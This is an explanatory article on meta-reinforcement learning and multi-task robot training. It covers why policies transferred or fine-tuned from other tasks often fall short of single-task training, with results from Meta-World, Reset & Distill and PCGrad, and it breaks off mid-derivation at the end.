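# Meta-reinforcement learning for many tasks, and why transferred policies fall short of single-task training

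## Tasks, policies and the ways to train for more than one task

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Engineers usually define the reward for a single task, so the resulting program can do little else. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) instead trains a program on a range of tasks, with the aim that it can adapt to any one of them within a few attempts. The question is how close such a program comes to one trained on a single task from the start, and what drawbacks the extra flexibility brings.

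*Adaptation of Quadruped Robot Locomotion with Meta-Learning* (Kuzhamuratov, Sorokin and colleagues, 2021) considers a four-legged robot that must walk forward on some days and backward on others. The paper also states a problem that motivates much of this research, which is that a controller transferred from another task is usually worse than one trained from scratch. Engineers could train a separate controller for each direction and load the right one each day, or retrain the forward controller to walk backward. They could also train one controller on both tasks, with or without a signal for which task applies. Another option is to let the robot take some steps and use the rewards to work out which direction to walk.

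### The basic terms

RL researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines an MDP as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ (the dynamics), a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$ (the length of an episode). For the robot, the state is its position, speed and joint angles, and an action is a set of new target angles for the joints. The dynamics are the physics of legs and floor, and the reward measures progress towards a destination. Forward days and backward days are different MDPs, even though only the reward differs between them.

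A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state; in current work it is nearly always a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to the horizon, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards $r_t$ along the way. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Many algorithms train a second network, called the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much return an action will bring, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates.

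Two such algorithms turn up again and again underneath the multi-task and meta-RL methods. Soft actor-critic (SAC), from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, is off-policy: it keeps past experience in a replay buffer and goes on learning from it, even though earlier versions of the policy collected it, and it adds a bonus for randomness so that the policy keeps exploring. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is on-policy: it collects a fresh batch of experience with the current policy, makes several passes over that batch while limiting the incentive to move far from the policy that produced it, and then collects another. (PPO's critic estimates the return from a state, and the algorithm compares what an action went on to earn with that estimate.)

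### Five training regimes

| Regime | Information about the task that reaches the policy | What changes at test time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task RL | None, since there is only one task | Nothing | A full training run for every task |
| Fine-tuning from another task | None directly; the new rewards act through weight updates | The weights, through further RL training | One earlier run, plus new experience on every new task |
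| Domain randomization | None | Nothing | One run over a wide range of simulator settings |
| Multi-task RL | The task's identity, usually as a label | Only the label | Experience on every task the policy will face |
| Meta-RL | Only what its own attempts reveal | Memory, an inferred task variable, or the weights | A large run across many tasks, then a few episodes on each new one |

Single-task RL trains a separate policy for each task. Two such policies would work well for the walking robot as long as someone knows which task it faces each day, but the second requires another full training run.

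Fine-tuning is meant to reduce the resources that second run needs. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, define a transfer problem by its sources, its target and a budget on the target side, which may be a number of interactions, an amount of computing or hours of human time. Transfer is negative when the result is worse than training on the target alone with the same budget. The budget matters because the same head start can look helpful after an hour of practice and harmful after a week. Researchers therefore measure the benefit by the initial jump in performance, the level at which learning flattens out, and the time needed to reach a fixed threshold.

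Domain randomization came out of robotics, where engineers train in a simulator and then run the policy on hardware whose mass and friction they know only roughly. They collect the uncertain quantities in a vector $\xi$, draw fresh values at the start of each episode, and look for the policy with the best average return. *Domain Randomization for Robust, Affordable and Effective Closed-loop Control of Soft Robots* (2023) gives the objective as

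$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,\xi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

With enough simulated experience, domain randomization yields a policy that is near-optimal on average over the simulators, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). Engineers can run this policy on the real machine without further training.

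An average over tasks is a good target when one behaviour suits them all, but it is useless for the walking robot. Suppose a step forward earns +1 on forward days and −1 on backward days, a step backward earns the reverse, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A policy with no information about which kind of day it is then earns zero on average from either step, however long it trains. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case, in which training without any estimate of the current task produces an average policy that is generally not optimal for any particular task.

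The boundary of this regime is blurry, though. A policy with memory can use the results of its last few steps to adjust to the friction it has just met, which is a form of adaptation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) trained memory-based policies this way and called it randomization.

Multi-task RL gives the policy the missing signal as an input. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) write this policy in *Meta-World* as $\pi(a|s,z)$, where $z$ identifies the current task. The usual encoding is a one-hot vector, with a one in the task's position and zeros elsewhere. The walking robot would need only one extra input, say 1 for forward and 0 for backward. Training maximises the average return over the tasks, and researchers then score the policy on those same tasks. Beck and colleagues point out that a one-hot label for an unfamiliar task carries no information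 about what the task requires, so generalising to it may be impossible.

Meta-RL does not give the policy a task label, so the policy has to infer the task from its own states, actions and rewards over a trial of several episodes. Training favours the way of adapting that earns the highest average return over the task distribution. Beck and colleagues illustrate this with a robot chef that must work in a stranger's kitchen. One could train the robot in a single kitchen and fine-tune it in the new one, but the initial training would not take the later fine-tuning into account. Meta-RL instead trains the robot across many kitchens, so that it practises adapting to a new one. This takes more data than training in a single kitchen, but only once. The adaptation procedure may also be less general, working well in kitchens like those used for training but poorly elsewhere.

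Researchers also combine the regimes. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) train one policy on many tasks, then fine-tune it on a new task with the ordinary RL algorithm. This is an alternative to meta-RL that doesn't need a meta-learning algorithm.

### New tasks and variants of old ones

Formally, a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and the same floor at 0.6 are two tasks, since their dynamics differ. Grigsby and colleagues make this explicit by defining a task as a pair of parameters, one that alters the dynamics and one that alters the reward. The definition is clean, but it counts even trivial changes as new tasks, so anyone can produce as many as they like by varying a parameter.

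Yu and colleagues therefore separate parametric from non-parametric variation. Reaching for a puck in two different spots is parametric variation, since the tasks differ by only a few coordinates, while no continuous parameter describes the difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window. They argue that a policy trained only on parametric variation is unlikely to learn quickly to open a door if its training included no doors. Mandi and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call changes of friction or running direction "variations", and say that adapting to them is inherently easier and that most meta-RL studies had tested nothing else. Their own tests involve tasks such as lifting blocks after training on picking up cups.

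By this standard, moving the robot forward and moving it backward are variants of one task, since only the destination changes. Yet they require opposite actions, whereas a small change in friction may require almost no change in behaviour. The word "variant" therefore describes how the tasks were generated, and one behaviour may not work for all of them.

Adapting to a task can also mean either learning a new skill or working out which known skill to use. Mandi and colleagues assume that a single observation is enough to reveal the task, as one frame of a video game shows whether it is Pong or Breakout, so the only difficulty is learning a new skill. On the robot's two kinds of day, the first observation is the same and both skills are familiar from training, so the only difficulty is finding out which one to use. A method can be good at one of these and very poor at the other, but the phrase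 "adapts to new tasks" covers both. Many disagreements about meta-RL stem from this ambiguity.

### The Meta-World benchmark

Yu and colleagues built Meta-World so that researchers could test multi-task RL and meta-RL on tasks that differ in kind. It contains 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm at a table, such as opening a drawer, pressing a button or inserting a peg. An action has four numbers, three for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper. An observation has 39 numbers, which give the positions of the hand, the gripper and up to two objects, the same readings from the previous step, and the coordinates of the goal. The tasks all draw on reaching, pushing and grasping, so learning one could in principle help with another.

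The object and goal positions also vary within each task. If the door were always in one place and the drawer in another, a policy could memorise those positions without learning anything about either object.

In the benchmark's MT10 and MT50 sets (MT for multi-task), one policy trains on 10 or all 50 tasks and is scored on those same tasks. In ML10 and ML45 (ML for meta-learning), it trains on 10 or 45 tasks and is scored on five held-out tasks that resemble the training tasks in structure. ML1 uses one task and holds out only positions, so it tests adaptation to variants of that task. The score is a success rate, and success typically means the object ends up within a few centimetres of its goal.

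*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version of the benchmark, in which a multi-task policy receives both the one-hot task label and the goal coordinates. A meta-RL policy receives no label and gets zeros in place of the goal, but it has ten episodes to adapt to an unfamiliar test task before scoring starts. A gap between MT10 and ML10 scores therefore reflects both the unfamiliar tasks and the missing information, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

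Meta-World's reward functions have also changed. McLean and colleagues found that the original functions had been replaced at some point without documentation. On the pick-and-place task, the old reward reaches about 1,200 per step, while the new one reaches at most 10. Published results from the two versions are not comparable, so a Meta-World figure means little unless its reward version is known. Their release offers both versions and adds intermediate task sets, MT25 and ML25, for laboratories that lack the resources to run all 50 tasks.

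### What a fair comparison with a specialist must fix

The same generalist can match a specialist or fall short of one, depending on what the experimenter holds equal. A comparison must specify at least the following.

- Data per task, and data in total. Give a specialist one million steps of experience. A generalist that spreads one million steps over ten tasks has had 100,000 on each; a generalist with ten million has had as much of each task as the specialist, and ten times as much overall. Either arrangement can pass for "the same data".
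- Gradient steps, meaning the number of updates to the network. SAC can update many times on old experience while PPO soon needs a new batch, so equal experience does not imply equal training. And if every batch contains ten tasks in equal parts, each task supplies only a tenth of the samples behind an update.
- Knowledge of the task. A specialist needs no label because its weights already embody the one task it will ever see. A multi-task policy with a label competes on roughly equal terms. A meta-RL policy starts out ignorant, and so does a supposedly single-task policy whose training randomized over slopes or surfaces.
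- Whether adaptation episodes count. Some studies add up the return from the first attempt onwards, while others allow a number of free episodes and score only what comes after. A robot that fails three times and then succeeds seven times has a success rate of 70% under the first rule and 100% under the second, if the second allows three free episodes.

He and Xu also recommend tuning the target-only baseline carefully and running both methods at several training budgets, since a faster start and a higher final level are different benefits. They would report the steps used in earlier training separately. That number determines whether a generalist is worth building. If training the generalist takes $C$ steps, adapting it takes $a$ steps per task, and training a specialist takes $s$ steps, the generalist uses less experience overall only when the number of tasks exceeds $C/(s-a)$. With $C$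 at 100 million, $s$ at 5 million and $a$ small enough to ignore, the threshold is 20 tasks. An engineer whose robot only needs to walk forward and backward would do better to train two specialists and switch between them.

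## Why a policy trained on one task often fails on another

Training a separate policy for each of two tasks takes two full training runs, so an engineer whose robot already walks forward has good reason to try reusing that policy. The simplest option is to run it unchanged on the new task, but it may do the wrong thing. Fine-tuning should correct this by training the policy on the new task, but it sometimes causes negative transfer, meaning that the fine-tuned policy performs worse than one trained from scratch. This failure is more puzzling because a policy trained from scratch starts with no useful knowledge.

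### Running the old policy unchanged

A policy learns how to act only in the states it visits during training. On a new task, the robot may start somewhere else, or make a small mistake early on and reach postures it never encountered in training. The network still outputs an action in these states, but it wasn't trained to choose a good one there, so the next state is likely to be even less familiar. If the dynamics change, the policy can also fail in familiar states, because the same command now has a different effect. Sometimes only the reward changes, such as when one task rewards the robot for moving forward and another for moving backward, so the best action in a familiar state is different.

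*Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2018) gives a clean example of a policy failing on a new task. The original task is to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum in one go, so the policy has to push back and forth to build up momentum. Joshi and Chowdhary took a policy that could do this and reversed only the sign of the control, so that a push to the left became a push to the right. The old policy still pushes at the right moments, but in the wrong direction, so each push slows the swing instead of amplifying it.

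They also used the old policy, which was wrong only by a minus sign, as a starting point for further learning on the reversed pendulum. The reversal makes no difference to a learner that starts from scratch. The learner that started from the old policy got stuck in a local optimum and never balanced the pendulum, and it used more samples than one that started from scratch.

Their own method keeps the old policy and corrects its actions. It first collects data with random actions and fits a model of how the new task responds. Suppose an action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $F(s)+Ba$ in the old task and to $F(s)-Ba$ in the new one. The method takes the gap between these two predictions, divides it by the learned effect of the control, here $-B$, and adds the result to the old action:

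$$a_{\text{new}} = a + \frac{[F(s)+Ba]-[F(s)-Ba]}{-B} = a - 2a = -a$$

Reversing the direction of every push balances the pendulum as well as before, because the old behaviour is still right once the policy adjusts for the new dynamics. The same kind of adjustment would not help a robot that must now walk backward, because its dynamics have not changed.

Systems that adapt by writing notes and code, without changing any weights, can make the same mistake. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows language-model agents through a set of games whose rules the player must discover. In one game, the horizontal controls reverse between the fourth and fifth levels, and in all three Opus 5 runs the agent carried the old direction into the fifth. In two of those runs, the agent then rewrote its scripts to require the direction as an input each time. This input serves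 roughly the same purpose as a task label in a multi-task policy.

Reusing a trained network unchanged on new tasks can make performance much worse. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) reports results for "action editors", networks that adjust the output of a frozen robot policy. After training on two simulated robot-arm tasks, one editor raised success on those tasks from 18% to 87%. On 18 other tasks, the same editor cut success from 23% to 5.4%, turning about 4% of attempts from failures into successes and about 22% from successes into failures. A design that adds a correction to the original action and otherwise leaves it unchanged lost only 3.5 percentage points. Training on more tasks reduced the loss for every design.

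### What can go wrong during fine-tuning

#### Too little exploration

A trained policy puts most of its probability on actions that worked before. RL can only reinforce actions that the policy tries, so if the right action for the new task has become extremely unlikely, its reward may never appear in the data. A fresh policy performs badly at first, but it tries a wider range of actions. The stuck pendulum fits this, although Joshi and Chowdhary did not test the explanation separately.

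There is a more direct test in Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They took ten Meta-World tasks and trained SAC on all 100 ordered pairs, with one million steps on each task. For the second task they carried over one component at a time: the policy network, the critic, or only the exploration, meaning that the old policy collected the first 10,000 steps of data where SAC normally acts at random. They score each pair by forward transfer,

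$$\text{FT} = \frac{\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}{1-\text{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}$$

where AUC is the average success rate over the whole of training. If a run from scratch averages 60% and a run with transfer averages 70%, forward transfer is 0.25.

Exploring with the old policy gave an average of 0.09, or 0.06 without the ten pairs in which both tasks are the same. It clearly helped in 28 pairs and clearly hurt in 9. The old policy's behavior can therefore hinder learning, but on these tasks it more often led the robot arm somewhere useful. However, the old policy only supplied early data here, and a policy network that is itself nearly deterministic could be a bigger obstacle.

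#### A critic calibrated to the old rewards

In the walking robot example, rewards are +1 and −1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. After long training on forward days, the critic's estimate for walking forward is about 100. On a backward day, the true value of continuing forward is −100. But many critics learn by bootstrapping, moving their estimate towards the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. The first such target is −1 + 0.99 × 100 = 98. Even if each round of updates moved the estimate all the way to its target, it would take about 69 rounds to reach zero, which is roughly where a new critic starts. Meanwhile, the policy shifts towards actions to which the old critic assigns high values.

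PPO uses its critic only as a baseline, but a wrong baseline can also do harm. *ADEPT* (2026) reports that a pretrained policy for a dexterous robot hand did well on a new task without further training, but ordinary PPO fine-tuning drove its success rate to 0% within a few updates. The paper attributes the collapse to several mismatches, including the changed reward and observations that were absent from pretraining. Its remedy is to warm up the critic on the new task first, then keep each PPO update close to the pretrained policy.

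If old critics hinder learning, starting with a new one should do little harm. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) tests this on six tasks, using the same pretrained policy throughout. A critic pretrained on stored data gave little or no improvement over a random one, and on several tasks it made learning worse. Even where it sped up early learning, the advantage faded. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) also finds that a critic pretrained on 64 tasks gives an early lead but later falls behind.

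The 2022 results from Wołczyk and colleagues seem to contradict this. The critic was the most useful thing to carry over, with an average forward transfer of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the policy network. But in their default setting each task gets a new output layer, so the critic keeps its internal features but not the final step that turns them into an estimate of return. In this setting, the critic clearly hurt in only 5 of the 100 pairs. When they kept the old output layer as well, it hurt in 19. We would expect this if a new task can reuse the critic's features but not its calibration.

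The features also have to stay trainable. When Wołczyk and colleagues froze them and trained only the critic's output layer, forward transfer fell to −1.29 and all 100 pairs did worse than training from scratch. In image recognition, by contrast, reusing frozen features is standard.

#### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's capacity to keep learning. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) reviews several ways in which RL may reduce it. One is that units become dormant. A unit in a typical network outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If this happens for nearly every input, almost no gradient passes through the unit, and training can hardly change its weights. Another is a fall in feature rank. The last hidden layer turns each state into a list of numbers, and the rank is the number of independent directions those lists span over many states. A low rank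 leaves the network with few distinctions from which to build a new policy or value estimate.

RL may be especially prone to both problems, since the critic's training targets change as the policy improves and change again when the task does. But neither measure is a reliable diagnostic. According to research that Ahn and colleagues cite, feature rank is only weakly related to plasticity when rewards are sparse, and dormant units matter only in some network architectures.

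#### Forgetting skills before they are needed

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) show in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* that forgetting can ruin performance on the new task, not just the old one. They divide the new task's states into those close to the start and those far from it, which the agent reaches only after getting through the close ones. Suppose the old policy is good in the far states and poor in the close ones. At first, all the training data comes from the close states. The updates that improve behaviour there also change weights the policy uses in the far states, and by the time the agent reaches those states it can no longer handle them.

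They reproduce this forgetting with a policy that has only two parameters. An agent on a line must walk right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. It observes $-c$ on the way out and $+c$ on the way back, and steps right with probability $\sigma(w \cdot o + b)$, where $o$ is the observation and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Pretraining covers only the way back. The policy can learn to go left there by making $w$ negative, and it will then already go right on the way out because the observation changes sign. It can also learn to go left by making $b$ negative, but then it goes left everywhere. To reach the apple, it later has to raise $b$, which makes it forget how to return. A small $c$ pushes training towards the second solution, and in their experiments a smaller $c$ produced more forgetting and less success.

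The same thing happens with real networks. In one task, a simulated arm must hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall, in a single episode. The pretrained policy could do the last two stages. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate at pushing around the wall had fallen to zero, and overall the policy performed almost the same as one trained from scratch. In the dungeon game NetHack, the starting policy had learned by imitating a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points. Plain fine-tuning made the policy worse, and it did not recover.

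The remedy is to keep rehearsing the old behaviour. One version stores states from pretraining and adds a penalty whenever the new policy's action probabilities there drift from the old ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of stored states and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two probability distributions. With this penalty, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. In NetHack, a variant that applies the penalty to the states the agent is currently visiting worked better and raised the score above 10,000. This variant failed completely on the arm because it also preserved the old policy's useless behaviour in the early stages. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that any such penalty can limit a policy if the old behaviour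 is poor.

Forgetting explains well why the benefit of pretraining disappears, but it does not by itself explain why a pretrained policy would do worse than one trained from scratch. A policy that had forgotten everything should in principle do as well as one starting from scratch.

### Reset & Distill

*Reset & Distill* is the most systematic attempt to show that policies trained on one task commonly do worse on a new task than policies trained from scratch. Ahn and colleagues begin with three Meta-World tasks: sweeping an object into a hole, pushing an object around a wall (push-wall) and closing a window. Both SAC and PPO can learn push-wall from scratch within three million steps. But after three million steps on sweeping, both completely failed to learn push-wall in the next three million, even though all the weights were free to change.

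During push-wall, the networks had many dormant units and low feature rank, as the plasticity explanation predicts, but two other indicators contradicted it. Ahn and colleagues then tried four remedies from the plasticity literature, including one that resets dormant units and one that preserves feature rank. With all of them, success on push-wall stayed far below the level reached by training from scratch. The networks then did much better on the third task, closing the window, where a network that had simply lost its capacity to learn should also have failed. The failure seems to depend on which task came before.

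To see how common this is, they selected 24 Meta-World tasks that can be learned from scratch in three million steps and sorted them by name into eight groups, such as Door, Push and Sweep. They ran 39 pairings of groups with ten random seeds and two algorithms, which made 780 two-task runs. The score is the success rate on the second task after fine-tuning minus the success rate on that task when trained from scratch.

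Negative scores were frequent, and the pattern depended on the tasks and their order. With SAC, the Plate tasks, in which the arm slides a plate, rarely made the next task harder to learn and were rarely harder to learn when they came second. The Push tasks did little harm when they came first but were harder to learn when they came second. The Sweep tasks caused harm when first and were also harder to learn when second. PPO was affected more than SAC overall. Its networks were half as wide in these runs, but PPO also did worse on a second set of simulated tasks where the two had networks of equal size. A simple lack of randomness doesn't explain PPO's trouble either, because Ahn and colleagues kept the standard deviation of its actions at 0.5 or more, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it kept trying different movements.

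However, the design is biased toward finding harm. Training from scratch succeeds nearly every time on the chosen tasks, so fine-tuning had almost no room to score higher. Only final success counts, so a policy that learned the second task in half the time would score no better. The 780 runs are good evidence that serious harm is common on these tasks, but they cannot show whether harm is more common than benefit.

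The method that gives the paper its name resets the policy and critic to random weights before each new task, then trains them on that task alone. The resulting expert generates data, and a second policy network learns to copy the expert's action probabilities. This second network also trains on a small stored sample from each earlier task, so it accumulates the skills from all the tasks without doing any RL.

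Ahn and colleagues compared this with other methods on sequences of eight tasks. They built an easy sequence from pairs that had shown no negative transfer, a hard one with six harmful pairs, and a third by shuffling eight tasks at random. ClonEx fine-tunes from task to task while rehearsing old behaviour; its PPO version is plain rehearsal. The table below gives the average difference in success rate from training from scratch, in percentage points.

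| Sequence and algorithm | Fine-tuning | ClonEx | Reset & Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, SAC | −9.6 | −5.7 | −0.2 |
| Easy, PPO | −37.9 | −42.5 | +2.5 |
| Hard, SAC | −50.0 | −51.3 | −4.1 |
| Hard, PPO | −62.4 | −60.8 | +2.5 |
| Random, SAC | −19.3 | −27.6 | −1.4 |
| Random, PPO | −42.5 | −43.8 | +1.3 |

ClonEx forgot almost nothing of its earlier tasks but still lost about half its potential success on the hard sequence, so rehearsal alone does not fix negative transfer. Reset & Distill scored near zero largely because it trains every task from scratch. This avoids negative transfer but also gives up any benefit from earlier tasks, as Ahn and colleagues acknowledge, and it requires a full training run for each task. *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the published version of the paper, adds that methods designed to increase positive transfer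 do not solve the problem either.

One group of researchers recommends wiping the old weights and another recommends protecting them, probably because the old and new tasks are related differently in each case. In the four-stage arm task, the old skills are part of the new task, so losing them is the main danger. Sweeping an object into a hole, however, is not a stage of pushing one around a wall. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, Ahn and colleagues reset the network but gave it the features from earlier tasks as an additional input. Access to those features was enough to make the network struggle again to learn push-wall.

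### Is a transferred policy usually worse?

Kuzhamuratov and colleagues start from the premise that a policy trained on one task often fails on another. This is hard to dispute when the policy runs unchanged on a task with a different best action. Results with fine-tuning have been mixed from early on.

Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to imitate expert players of 13 Atari games, then used its weights as the starting point for RL on seven others. After three million frames of Breakout, the pretrained network scored 216, while a randomly initialized one scored 29. They suggest that the pretrained network had already learned to track a ball and move a paddle from Pong, one of the 13 games. Pretraining also saved millions of frames in Star Gunner and Video Pinball. It helped mostly early in training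 in Krull and Road Runner, and had no significant benefit in Gopher.

On Robotank, the pretrained network did worse than the randomly initialized one, scoring 23 against 34 after ten million frames. Robotank was the only game with a first-person 3D view, so what the network learned from the earlier games may have been of little use. But the pretrained network was slightly ahead at three million frames, 11.0 to 9.8, so an experiment that stopped there would have found that pretraining helped slightly. Parisotto and colleagues also found that training for too long on the source games hurt transfer, and they limited that training to four million frames per game.

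The clearest evidence against the claim that transferred policies usually fall short of single-task training comes from Wołczyk and colleagues, who tested transfer on 100 task pairs. When they carried over both the policy network and the critic, with new output layers, learning was better than from scratch on 58 pairs, worse on 4 and not clearly different on 38. When the old policy also did the early exploration, learning was better on 70 pairs, worse on 1 and not clearly different on 29.

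These results and those of Ahn and colleagues come from the same family of robot-arm tasks, and both include SAC. Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. If a fine-tuned policy reaches 100% success quickly and a fresh one reaches it slowly, Wołczyk and colleagues score this as a gain, while Ahn and colleagues score it as zero. This difference in scoring can't explain a complete failure like push-wall. The studies also differed in their choice of tasks, network depth, length of training on the first task and treatment of output layers, and neither study separates the effects of these differences.

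More recent measurements suggest that whether transfer helps depends more on the new task than on the old one. *Disentangling Transfer* had already reported this. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fine-tunes between all pairs of tasks in several sequences and compares each result with training from scratch. In the sequence trained with SAC, three tasks went worse than from scratch after almost any other task. In the sequence from the Atari game Space Invaders, transfer was mostly positive. The paper also reports that fine-tuning a policy on the task it has just learned may help surprisingly little if the experimenter empties the replay buffer and replaces the output layer. The first data then comes from nearly random actions, and learning from it can undo the skill.

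Reusing an old policy tends to help when the task changes only mildly. When Joshi and Chowdhary added wind to parts of a grid that an agent had learned to cross, a learner starting from the old policy reached the top reward in about 120,000 steps, compared with about 170,000 for one starting from scratch. In the same paper, starting from the old policy hindered learning on the reversed pendulum. Since nobody can be sure in advance whether an old policy will help on a new task, *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a statistical test, run when the task arrives, to decide whether to start from earlier knowledge or from scratch.

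Training on a wider range of earlier tasks makes the change to a new task less abrupt, but it can also limit how much the agent improves afterward. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world called Banyan, in which an agent fetches and combines objects to make a goal object. They trained agents with PPO on ten successive sets of tasks and varied how many maps and recipe structures each set contained. With 256 of each, the usual drop in success rate at the start of a new set almost disappeared. But these agents then improved little with further training. Their success rate at the end of a set rose only from 0.79 on the third set to 0.81 on the tenth, while agents with 16 maps and 16 structures rose from 0.69 on the first set to 0.94 on the tenth.

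The agents with the most varied tasks were still learning. Their success on the first set of tasks rose from 0.77 to 0.93 during the experiment, without further practice on that set. Seth and colleagues conclude that the updates kept refining what all the tasks have in common, to the detriment of what was specific to the current ones. Replay of earlier tasks, separate output layers, larger networks and a remedy for lost plasticity all failed to restore progress. The researchers compared each agent's success with its own earlier success, not with that of a fresh agent, so the stall is not necessarily negative transfer.

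## Why training on many tasks at once can lower performance on each

Training on all the tasks together avoids some of the problems of learning them one after another. Earlier tasks stay in the data, so the network keeps training on them, and no task has to start from a critic calibrated entirely to a different one. But one shared network can do worse than several separate ones. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, trained a single SAC policy on the ten MT10 tasks from Meta-World, and it learned fewer than half of them, while ten separate SAC agents eventually learned all ten.

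When tasks share a network, learning one can harm the learning of another, which researchers call interference. It can happen because two tasks need opposite changes to the same weights, or because one task produces updates so large that they outweigh those from the other tasks.

### Conflicting gradients

A task's gradient has one number for each weight in the network. It gives the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the task's return fastest. (Papers usually minimise losses instead, which flips every sign but changes nothing below.) Ordinary multi-task training adds up the gradients of all the tasks and moves the weights a small step in the direction of the sum.

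A small step in direction $d$ changes the return on task $i$ roughly in proportion to $g_i \cdot d$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that return. Two tasks' gradients conflict when $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is negative, because a small step along either gradient then raises the return on its own task and lowers the return on the other.

In a network with only two weights, the gradients for tasks 1 and 2 might be $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. These gradients conflict because their dot product is −2. The ordinary update follows their sum, $(-1, 1)$, whose dot product is −1 with $g_1$ and 3 with $g_2$, so the update makes the policy worse at task 1 and better at task 2.

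Yu and colleagues' remedy is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2 = (1,0) + \tfrac{2}{5}(-2,1) = (0.2,\ 0.4)$$

$$g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1 = (-2,1) + 2\,(1,0) = (0,\ 1)$$

The new sum is $(0.2, 1.4)$. Its dot products with the original gradients are 0.2 and 1.0, so a small step now helps both tasks. With more tasks, PCGrad repeats the projection for each task's gradient against the other tasks' gradients in random order. It leaves non-conflicting gradients unchanged.

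This protection reduces the gain in total return. The two updates in the example have the same length, but for a given small step size the ordinary one raises the total by 3 − 1 = 2 units and PCGrad's raises it by only 1.2, because the ordinary sum is the steepest direction for the total. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict is not harmful by itself. They expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the curvature is high, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. The dominant task then gains less than expected from its gradient, while the other task loses more.

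Gradient conflict is also so common that it is a poor warning sign. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* compares policy gradients across 112 robot tasks and finds that 49.5% of pairs conflict, with an average cosine of almost exactly zero. Random directions in a large network would give about the same result. *MorphAct* (2026) reports conflict in about 48% of comparisons between different robot tasks, but also in 39% to 43% of comparisons between batches from the same task. Much of the measured conflict is therefore ordinary variation between batches. Still, in the same experiments, a single update for one task increased the loss on 22 to 46 of 64 other tasks.

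The amount of conflict may also depend on the training method. For language models, *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) derives that tasks interfere less under RL than under supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies given answers. In RL the model learns from answers it generated itself, which the paper argues requires smaller updates that overlap less between tasks.

Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad solved all ten MT10 tasks and about 70% of the MT50 tasks, using about 2 million fewer samples than separate agents on MT10 and about 15 million fewer on MT50. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks. It adds that the random task order matters a lot in practice, which suggests that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient isn't always right.

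*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) poses a more serious challenge to PCGrad and several similar methods. It compared them with simply adding up the losses, and combined this plain sum with standard techniques from single-task RL, including a larger replay buffer, a penalty on large policy weights and normalized rewards. None of the special methods then did significantly better than the sum on MT10 or MT50, although PCGrad's average on MT50 was slightly higher. Training with the sum took about 15 hours on MT50, while PCGrad needed more than a week because it computes a separate gradient for every task.

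Kurin and colleagues also proved that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the tasks, with weights that change from step to step. The example above shows how. Collecting the terms of the two projections gives

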